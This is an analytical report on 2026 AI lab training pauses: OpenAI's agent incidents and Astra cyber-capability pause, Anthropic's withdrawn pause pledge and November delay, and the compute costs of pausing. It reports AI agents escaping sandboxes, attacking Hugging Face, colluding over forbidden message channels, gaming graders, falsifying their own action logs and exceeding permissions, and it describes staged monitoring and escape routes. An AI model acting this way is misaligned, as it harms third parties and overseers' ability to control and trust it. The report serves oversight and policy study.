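Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test. Even without that problem, a perfect score would not have shown that Astra could find new flaws in well-defended systems, which is harder than attacking known ones.

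On August 7 OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, because it "cannot rule out" that the model is Critical. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of the danger, whereas in March 2019 the FAA wanted evidence that the 737 MAX was unsafe before grounding it.

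This decision took about a day, whereas the staff who saw agents misbehaving in May and June let them continue. A likely reason is that OpenAI had agreed years earlier on what to do about a model with Critical abilities. It had no comparable rule for agents that exchanged forbidden messages, so on-call staff had to judge how serious that was. OpenAI has since begun writing such a rule, which will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can order a stop.

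The August 7 announcement said that Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". That was accurate but incomplete. OpenAI did not disclose until its technical report, nearly three weeks later, that one of the models that broke into its own systems on July 19 came from the same family as Astra, though its training after the base model was different.

On August 18, "a significant number" of Astra jobs inside OpenAI were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first so that the pause would not delay the research it was meant to make room for. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the finding that it had reached the threshold, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted.

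### What OpenAI rebuilt before training again

By August 18 OpenAI had more strongly isolated any program that a model writes, cut back its research clusters' connections to the internet, and begun using its own models to search for remaining gaps. It moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

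The largest change was in monitoring. OpenAI already watched many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack on Hugging Face began. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship that summer. It works in stages:

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a word or part of a word.
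2. If they find something suspicious, larger AI systems examine the agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works.
3. If a serious breach looks likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step reverses the burden of proof from June 27, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, so a lab that runs agents on 1,000 chips would need another 200 to monitor them. That need is permanent, and managers will be tempted to cut monitoring whenever chips are short.

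OpenAI calculated that its new system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding that kind of behaviour. The monitors wouldn't have that advantage with behaviour OpenAI hadn't seen before.

The case for restarting in August has the same problem. OpenAI had closed the routes that agents used in July and tested its defences, but the July 7 restart had already shown that agents could find another route within a day of a repair.

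### The September escape

On September 20, five to seven weeks after the summer pause ended, another agent escaped its network restrictions. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent was working on an information-search task and had no permission to use the internet. It found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

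According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should have followed failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

A faulty switch can't explain the whole delay, because someone knew about the alert by the eighteenth minute. That person may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the deadline for a manual stop was about 45 minutes after the escape began, and staff missed it by roughly two hours. As far as anyone knows, two and a half hours of questions to a chatbot did little harm. In July, agents had taken over a research cluster in about twice that time.

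OpenAI then stopped much more than the one run. TechSpot describes a halt to training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparation for AI that can improve itself, wrote that "all inference" for those models, meaning any running of them, remained stopped. By his account, staff could not use them even without tools. GPT-6 Astra stayed available to customers.

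The company disclosed the escape and the pause on Friday, September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dated the decision to that day, a few hours after OpenAI had said it was reviewing other incidents involving federal websites. But Carroll wrote that the models "remain" stopped, which suggests the pause had already begun. Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, so the pause must have begun on September 20. OpenAI therefore seems to have halted training immediately, and outsiders learned of it five days later.

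Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a replacement in a new run with more alignment work. That plan treats the model's behaviour, as well as the sandbox, as part of the fault.

On October 23, OpenAI described its new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had moved frontier training and testing to offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them at length. The attacking agents looked for ways out of the sandboxes, new paths to the internet, and ways for separate agents to communicate. They also found a flaw in widely used third-party software, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

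Taking frontier training offline was a bigger change than anything OpenAI had done in August. According to *OpenAI відновлює навчання ШІ, але без доступу до Інтернету* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian), the company had reduced the number of internet connections after the Hugging Face attack but kept some for uses such as logging and checking identities. It now judged that frontier training should have no internet access until its alignment and monitoring improve. A model trained this way can't practise on live websites, which probably makes it less capable.

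Training had been running for 22 days by the time outsiders could read any of this. On September 28, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, full arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on the framework, so the October restart can't have rested on a finished one.

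OpenAI later addressed the slow stop as well. Its November 18 policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers safeguards from research to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) (in Japanese) reports that the company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in June nobody gave one.

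### The four intervals

| Interval | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 54 days, from May 26 to July 19 | At most 18 minutes |
| Decision | About 5.5 hours for ExploitGym, and up to 12 days for the training pause | Same day, or up to 5 days if OpenAI decided on September 25 |
| Execution | About a day to block ExploitGym, and 10 days to shut down the last version of the main model | About 2.5 hours for the run that escaped |
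| Restart | 2 weeks for models meant for release, longer for the largest planned run | 11 days |

The summer recognition time is 22 days if counted from the June 27 alert and 14 days if counted from the July 5 discovery. But May is the fairest starting point, because employees saw both the messages and the internet access that month.

OpenAI moved much faster in September, as the Finnish newspaper study would predict for a second change of the same kind. But most of the gain came from monitoring that OpenAI added during its first pause, which would have helped it notice a problem sooner even without experience of running a halt. In July, agents were on the internet for eleven and a half days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them, compared with 15 minutes in September.

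### What METR's investigators could check

OpenAI let outsiders examine the July attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment from the company, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what agents had done.

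Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board that appeared on July 8, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Over 90% of those active on the board while the attack was growing joined quickly. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group.

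The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI also describes this motive in its blog post but gives it less weight. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop agents that are trying to deceive the grader.

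A second difference bears directly on OpenAI's new safeguards. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received. But monitoring depends on that record being accurate, and the investigators had no remit to test whether it was.

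Their remit was narrow in other ways. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, a period that OpenAI chose, according to a follow-up post under the same title by Greenblatt (2026). That left out nearly everything that bears on how fast the company responded:

- the messages and internet access that employees saw in May
- the attack on OpenAI's own systems, including the hours between the alert of July 19 and the stop
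- OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans for preventing another attack

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' own report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked it. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only source for the 54 days of recognition time and the advice not to stop the test on June 27.

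These admissions are more believable because they embarrass the company. Platformer pointed out that no US rule had required OpenAI to publish so much. Still, OpenAI decided which of its failures to describe and when. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reported that the company kept quiet for weeks about another case while it dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. In that case, agents had taken over a wiki page to exchange messages.

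### How much credit the pauses deserve

On a generous reading, OpenAI proved that a frontier lab can stop. No regulator ordered either pause, and rivals were free to keep training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra slowdown might be the first public case of a lab holding back a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Altman, quoted by DIGIT, said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI gave up weeks of frontier training on at least some models, and competitors might have used that time to catch up.

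Critics can answer that OpenAI paused in July only after its agents had broken into another company. By then its staff had not acted on warnings in May and June, and in July they had restarted the tests too early. The August restart was also too early, judging by what happened on September 20, and Kahn concluded that the August fixes had not been enough. Both pauses were partial, and the first did not keep Astra from reaching customers in early September.

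The evidence from July mostly supports the critics. OpenAI could evidently stop a test in hours, and by June 27 it had the information it needed to do so, but it had no rule that would have made someone act on that information. Hugging Face was harmed because OpenAI recognized the problem too slowly, and a quick pause afterwards could not undo the harm.

The September pause fits the generous reading better, because OpenAI halted its most advanced work over an escape that had caused no known damage, which it had not done in the spring. But that judgement depends on the escape having been isolated. According to Kahn, the research organisation Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and OpenAI had not confirmed or denied it when he wrote. If Transluce was right, the new monitors may have missed something more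 serious than the incident they caught.

Whether OpenAI waited long enough before restarting is harder to judge. Two days in July was clearly too short. In two weeks over the summer, OpenAI improved detection but did not achieve reliable containment. The 11 days in September may have been more useful, though shorter, because cutting off the internet removes many possible escape routes at once, including ones nobody has found. The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure on its own, since a longer pause that repairs one known gap can achieve less than a shorter one that makes a whole class of gaps irrelevant.

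However, containment doesn't change the agents' behaviour. When OpenAI paused internal use of another model to build new safeguards, the blogger behind thezvi praised the pause but objected that a model that will get around its instructions is still misaligned even when it is better confined. OpenAI has partly addressed this objection. It decided to retrain the model that escaped in September, and eight days after the escape it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model exceeded its permissions. But the company can't yet show that its training has removed the tendency to get around instructions, which is presumably why it kept internet access off when training resumed.

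When OpenAI announced the September pause, it said it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, Condon reported.

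## Anthropic's pause pledge, its removal and the 2026 training delay

OpenAI twice decided to pause training, both times after its agents had escaped. Anthropic had promised in September 2023 to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, without waiting for an incident. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, apparently without ever having to act on it. That November, it delayed training its next model, although no incident or rule required it to.

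### The promise to stop

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards to it. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 includes classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of a model's weights.

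Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

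Suppose a model is due to reach a threshold in March and its safeguards won't be ready until June. Under the pause pledge, the company loses up to three months of training and sales. Executives who want to sell the model in March therefore have a strong reason to lend engineers to the safeguards team in January. Anthropic (2026) called this incentive an "internal forcing function" and judged that it had worked. The company built its ASL-3 classifiers to comply with the RSP and activated them in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP.

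The thresholds worked less well, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards even when it was unsure. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and its uncertainty weakened the argument for action.

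Anthropic had loosened some terms of its policy before 2026. In October 2024, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help as an automatic trigger for higher safeguards and made it a trigger for more testing instead, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The same revision made the policy stricter in one respect by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

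### What replaced it

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

One reason was the uncertainty about thresholds. Another was that the US government had shown less interest in AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. The company also thought the higher levels might require safeguards that no single developer could build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

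Anthropic had left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, and it acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure by defining them so that they were easy to meet. It decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. That choice deserves some credit, because openly withdrawing a promise misleads people less than keeping it by redefining its terms.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of publication. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets goals that it publicly grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether each assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the company's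 Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix, but they now depend on what competitors do. The first three rows of this table summarise those promises, and the last row describes the situation they do not cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
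| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safety is at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing about delay |

People worried about an AI race expect the last situation, and it is close to how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the industry in November. The appendix also requires clear or strong evidence before either promise of delay applies, so Anthropic is free to continue when it is unsure about its competitors.

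Anthropic revised the RSP more often after version 3.0. It had issued four versions in the policy's first twenty months, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of July 8 lists four in the nineteen weeks after version 3.0. This resembles the pattern at the Finnish newspapers, where one change made another of the same type more likely. However, some of the later versions may contain only small edits.

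### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful developer pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

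Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gave rough numbers for this argument. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful lab develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. The careful lab would then lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

However, this assumes that no rivals follow. Let *q* be the chance that rivals pause too, and suppose, again only for illustration, that a joint pause raises the chance of a good outcome to 90%. Pausing first is worthwhile if 90*q* + 60(1 − *q*) exceeds 80, which requires *q* to be above two-thirds, and few people would be that confident that a lab's competitors would pause.

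The result changes if the lab can resume. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposed a pause in which one lab stops its capability research on terms it defines itself, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if the others don't follow. If a short failed pause lowers the chance of a good outcome only from 80% to 78%, pausing is worthwhile when *q* is above one-sixth.

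Irving acknowledges that his proposal requires someone to decide whether rivals have really followed, and that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. But under his plan a lab would go first and give its competitors time to respond, whereas Anthropic's appendix promises to match competitors once they are demonstrably safe. The difference is important because if every lab waits for proof about the others, none will start.

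The argument also assumes that the lab making it is the careful one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, attacked this assumption in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", a strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander had criticised that autumn. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. According to Buterin, Alexander also wants to keep a fallback in which those companies race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. Buterin replied that people who openly want to dominate have in effect the same plan, since both groups think they are the good guys and should therefore accelerate.

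His objection also applies to Anthropic's reasoning. Any lab that considers itself safer than its rivals can make the same argument, so all of them could use it to justify racing. In the example above, if the chance of a good outcome with a rival in the lead is 78% instead of 60%, even an indefinite pause is worthwhile when *q* is above one-sixth.

Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, rejects this kind of calculation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. His argument is decisive only if a more careless lab taking the lead would not make the same disaster more likely, and Anthropic argues that it would.

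### A summer pause and the first essay

Anthropic paused some training about five months after it removed the pledge. At the start of September 2026, it disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Two incidents reported in late July led to the pause. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

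Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers had been moving to security work since April. Version 3.0 ties its promises of delay to competitors, not incidents, so Anthropic seems to have made this decision at its own discretion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

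Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued on September 12 for a slower pace in general and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

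He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

The essay did not commit Anthropic to training more slowly. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step Anthropic took alone was to admit embedded outside evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress would require coordination with other companies and governments.

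In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Days later, Anthropic said in an amended investor filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In version 3.0, the corresponding threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

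The pledge in force until February would have forbidden further training unless suitable safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 instead commits Anthropic at this point to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and assess alignment systematically. Anthropic must also publish Risk Reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It can do all of this while training its next model.

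### What Anthropic announced on November 30

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), combined proposals for legislation with several steps Anthropic had taken or was about to take on its own. News reports sometimes merged these steps. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by describing a paused release, although the six-week delay applies to pretraining.

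| Activity | What changes | What continues | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next model | The start moves from November to January | Other research and development | At least six weeks |
| General releases | No new frontier models go on general release | Customers keep the models already on sale | Until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve |
| Internal deployment | Anthropic limited staff use of one frontier model | Limited use, along with further testing | Not public |
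| Staffing | Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety work, and more than 100 others are moving | Capabilities research by those who remain | Not public |
| Using new models for capabilities research | A 14-day wait after training | Safety and security research with the new model | An experiment |

The pretraining delay was meant mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the next model's alignment and better protect its weights. According to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He might extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

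Anthropic paused general releases because it found that its classifiers did not meet the standard it thought more capable models required. This delayed some launches. Amodei described the restriction on internal use in the past tense, so it may already have ended.

The transferred staff come from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and the running of finished models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, those now moving include several of Anthropic's most senior capabilities leads. The transfers may prove the most lasting of the steps, since it is harder for a team to get its leaders back than to start a postponed training run. They are also some evidence against the prediction that labs need months to make deep changes, although more than 100 people had not finished moving and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing power was moved with them.

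The 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants governments to require of every frontier developer. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and Parekh reports that he described the voluntary steps as a whole that way too, but Amodei also hopes to formalise them over time.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pretraining delay disrupted anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Both points are speculative, but Anthropic could settle the matter by letting its embedded evaluators compare the original training schedule with the new one and publish what they find.

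### Whether rivals used the time

Events in 2026 partly test the argument against pausing alone. Anthropic feared that competitors would carry on while it stopped, but OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training that summer. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

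OpenAI is unlikely to have planned its own delay in those few hours, so Anthropic's announcement probably did not cause it. The two companies had seen similar incidents and faced similar pressure. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. A lab that pauses won't necessarily be the only one, but nobody has shown that one lab's pause makes another more likely.

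The claim that a lab loses its influence when it falls behind is also overstated. Amodei's "race to the top" means setting an example that others copy because job candidates, customers and the press reward it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He concedes in a footnote that this approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because leading also pushes others to go faster.

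These pauses lasted weeks. Nobody has tested what happens when a leading lab stops for a year while its rivals, including those in China, continue. Anthropic's argument is strongest in that case, but it does little to justify refusing a six-week pause.

### Six weeks or two to three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be about half of it.

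By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate how far a given measure moves the dates of future milestones. The model's inputs are very uncertain, so each result is the median of a wide range. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

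The estimated setback is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff can go on finding better algorithms and improving existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they learn. As a rough check, the setback can be calculated as the length of the delay times the share of progress that stops. If half of all progress stopped, a 42-day delay would set Anthropic back 21 days. A setback of two to three days implies that only about 5% to 7% of progress stopped. This formula is not the group's model, but it suggests that anyone arguing for a much larger setback would have to show that much more of Anthropic's progress depended on starting that run in November.

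The same group estimates that the 14-day wait could matter more than the pretraining delay. The pretraining delay happens once, but the wait applies to every new frontier model, so its effects add up. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström's simpler calculation, which was meant to be generous, multiplied 14 days by six more generations of models to get 84 days. He assumed no progress during the waits, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is presumably why Lifland's figures are lower.

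Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland considers how much later dangerous AI arrives. A six-week slip in the next release could lose Anthropic customers even if it delayed dangerous AI by only a few days. But if Lifland is right, the slip also sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days, and Amodei's comparison overstates how much of its technical lead Anthropic gave up.

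Neither figure measures whether the next model will be safer. Six weeks of security work could prevent someone from stealing the weights, which would be valuable even if the model's abilities arrived on almost the same date. According to Parekh, Amodei has reported that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Without knowing how serious the issues were, outsiders can't say how much safer the weights have become.

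### A voluntary delay or a withdrawn promise

Amodei's explanation for the delay closely resembles the reasoning of the 2023 policy. He wrote that training had to wait because Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. But the 2023 policy was supposed to set the standard before anyone knew what Anthropic would have to give up to meet it, whereas in November Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay together.

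A rule set in advance gives product teams a reason to build safeguards early, as happened with ASL-3, and shortens decision time, as OpenAI's framework did with Astra in August. Without a rule, someone at Anthropic has to win the argument for each delay, perhaps against colleagues watching a rival's launch.

The pledge was less binding than it sounded, because Anthropic had made it voluntarily and could rewrite it. It did so before the pledge had required it to pause. The company said that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The pledge therefore gave no protection to anyone who had relied on it for that situation, and they will have less reason to believe a future one.

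Discretion also has advantages. The ambiguous biology tests show how hard it is to write a good threshold years ahead, and Anthropic's leaders could respond in July to behaviour that may not have been foreseen when the policy was written. A delay that happens also protects people more than a promise that goes unused. For this one model, the November delay was probably better than the old pledge would have been once Anthropic had decided it could not keep it. But discretion is worse for later models, because it gives staff and outsiders nothing to hold the company to.

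A narrower promise might keep some of the benefits of both. Anthropic could publish which security and alignment results it requires before starting the postponed run, and name who will judge them. Amodei's stated condition, that the company be satisfied with its progress by January, lets Anthropic both set the standard and decide whether it has been met.

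## What a pause costs in computing contracts, capital, staff and market position

When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November 2026, it still had to pay for the chips it had reserved. It also had new shareholders, employees with equity, and rivals that could use the time to catch up. The cost of idle chips is the easiest to calculate, but it is probably smaller than the cost of disappointing customers and investors.

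### What the labs owe for computing power

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent future computing capacity, and the buyer often has to pay even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. If the 2030 figure includes the first year, payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, so a pause in that period would cost more than one of the same length in the first year.

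Press reports also give smaller totals, depending on what they count. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) puts cloud computing alone at $475 billion or more, and the total with chip leases at up to $750 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $630 billion for seven contracts and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of it, or about $441 billion.

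The investment firm InterCapital describes the terms of three large agreements:

| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $100 billion of cloud computing over 10 years | About 2036 |
| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, starting in 2027 | 2031 |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month, up to $45 billion in total | May 2029 |

Either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. Giving notice wouldn't help with a six-week pause, because Anthropic would owe $3.75 billion for the notice period and the pause would be over before the payments stopped. Leaving is also risky because SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's direct competitor xAI, might not offer the same capacity again. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

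Other companies have also borrowed or given guarantees because they expect Anthropic to pay. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. The research organisation Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, including roughly $35 billion for Google's chips. Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of the chip financing if Anthropic stops paying. A six-week pause would be far too short to trigger that support, but a pause of a year or more might do so if it drove customers away.

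There is no comparable public list for OpenAI, which filed its own S-1 confidentially in June 2026. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wanted to make its finances more stable before going public, especially because of its large computing obligations.

### Six weeks of idle chips

A lab that pauses one activity wastes money only on the chips for which it can't find other work:

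cost of idle capacity = annual compute bill × share used by the paused work × weeks/52 × share that cannot be reused

Suppose Anthropic delays pretraining for six weeks. The $70.7 billion due over 12 months can stand in for the annual bill, although a little of it is for things other than computing. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of its computing goes to pretraining, so assume 30%. Assume also that staff find other work for four-fifths of those chips:

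$70.7 billion × 0.30 × 6/52 × 0.20 = $0.49 billion

A pause in all research would affect much more of the computing budget. Herrera and Kahn report that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The $9.7 billion may be the total for both. Tully puts compute costs at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and first-quarter costs were below that quarter's revenue of about $4.7 billion. On these figures, the half-year total was at most about $10.3 billion, but the two amounts Herrera and Kahn report add up to $12.1 billion. Research accounted for about 75% of the spending if $9.7 billion is the total, and 80% if it covers research alone. The table uses 75%.

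| Share that cannot be reused | Six-week cost if pretraining stops (30%) | Six-week cost if all research stops (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.4 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 50% | $1.2 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 20% | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion |

Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it listed. The $0.49 billion cost in the main example is 0.4% of that, and Microsoft spent a similar share of its reserves, half a percent, on its 2002 security halt. The worst case in the table would cost Anthropic 5%. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Under the main example's assumptions, a delay of that length would cost Anthropic about $1 billion in idle pretraining chips.

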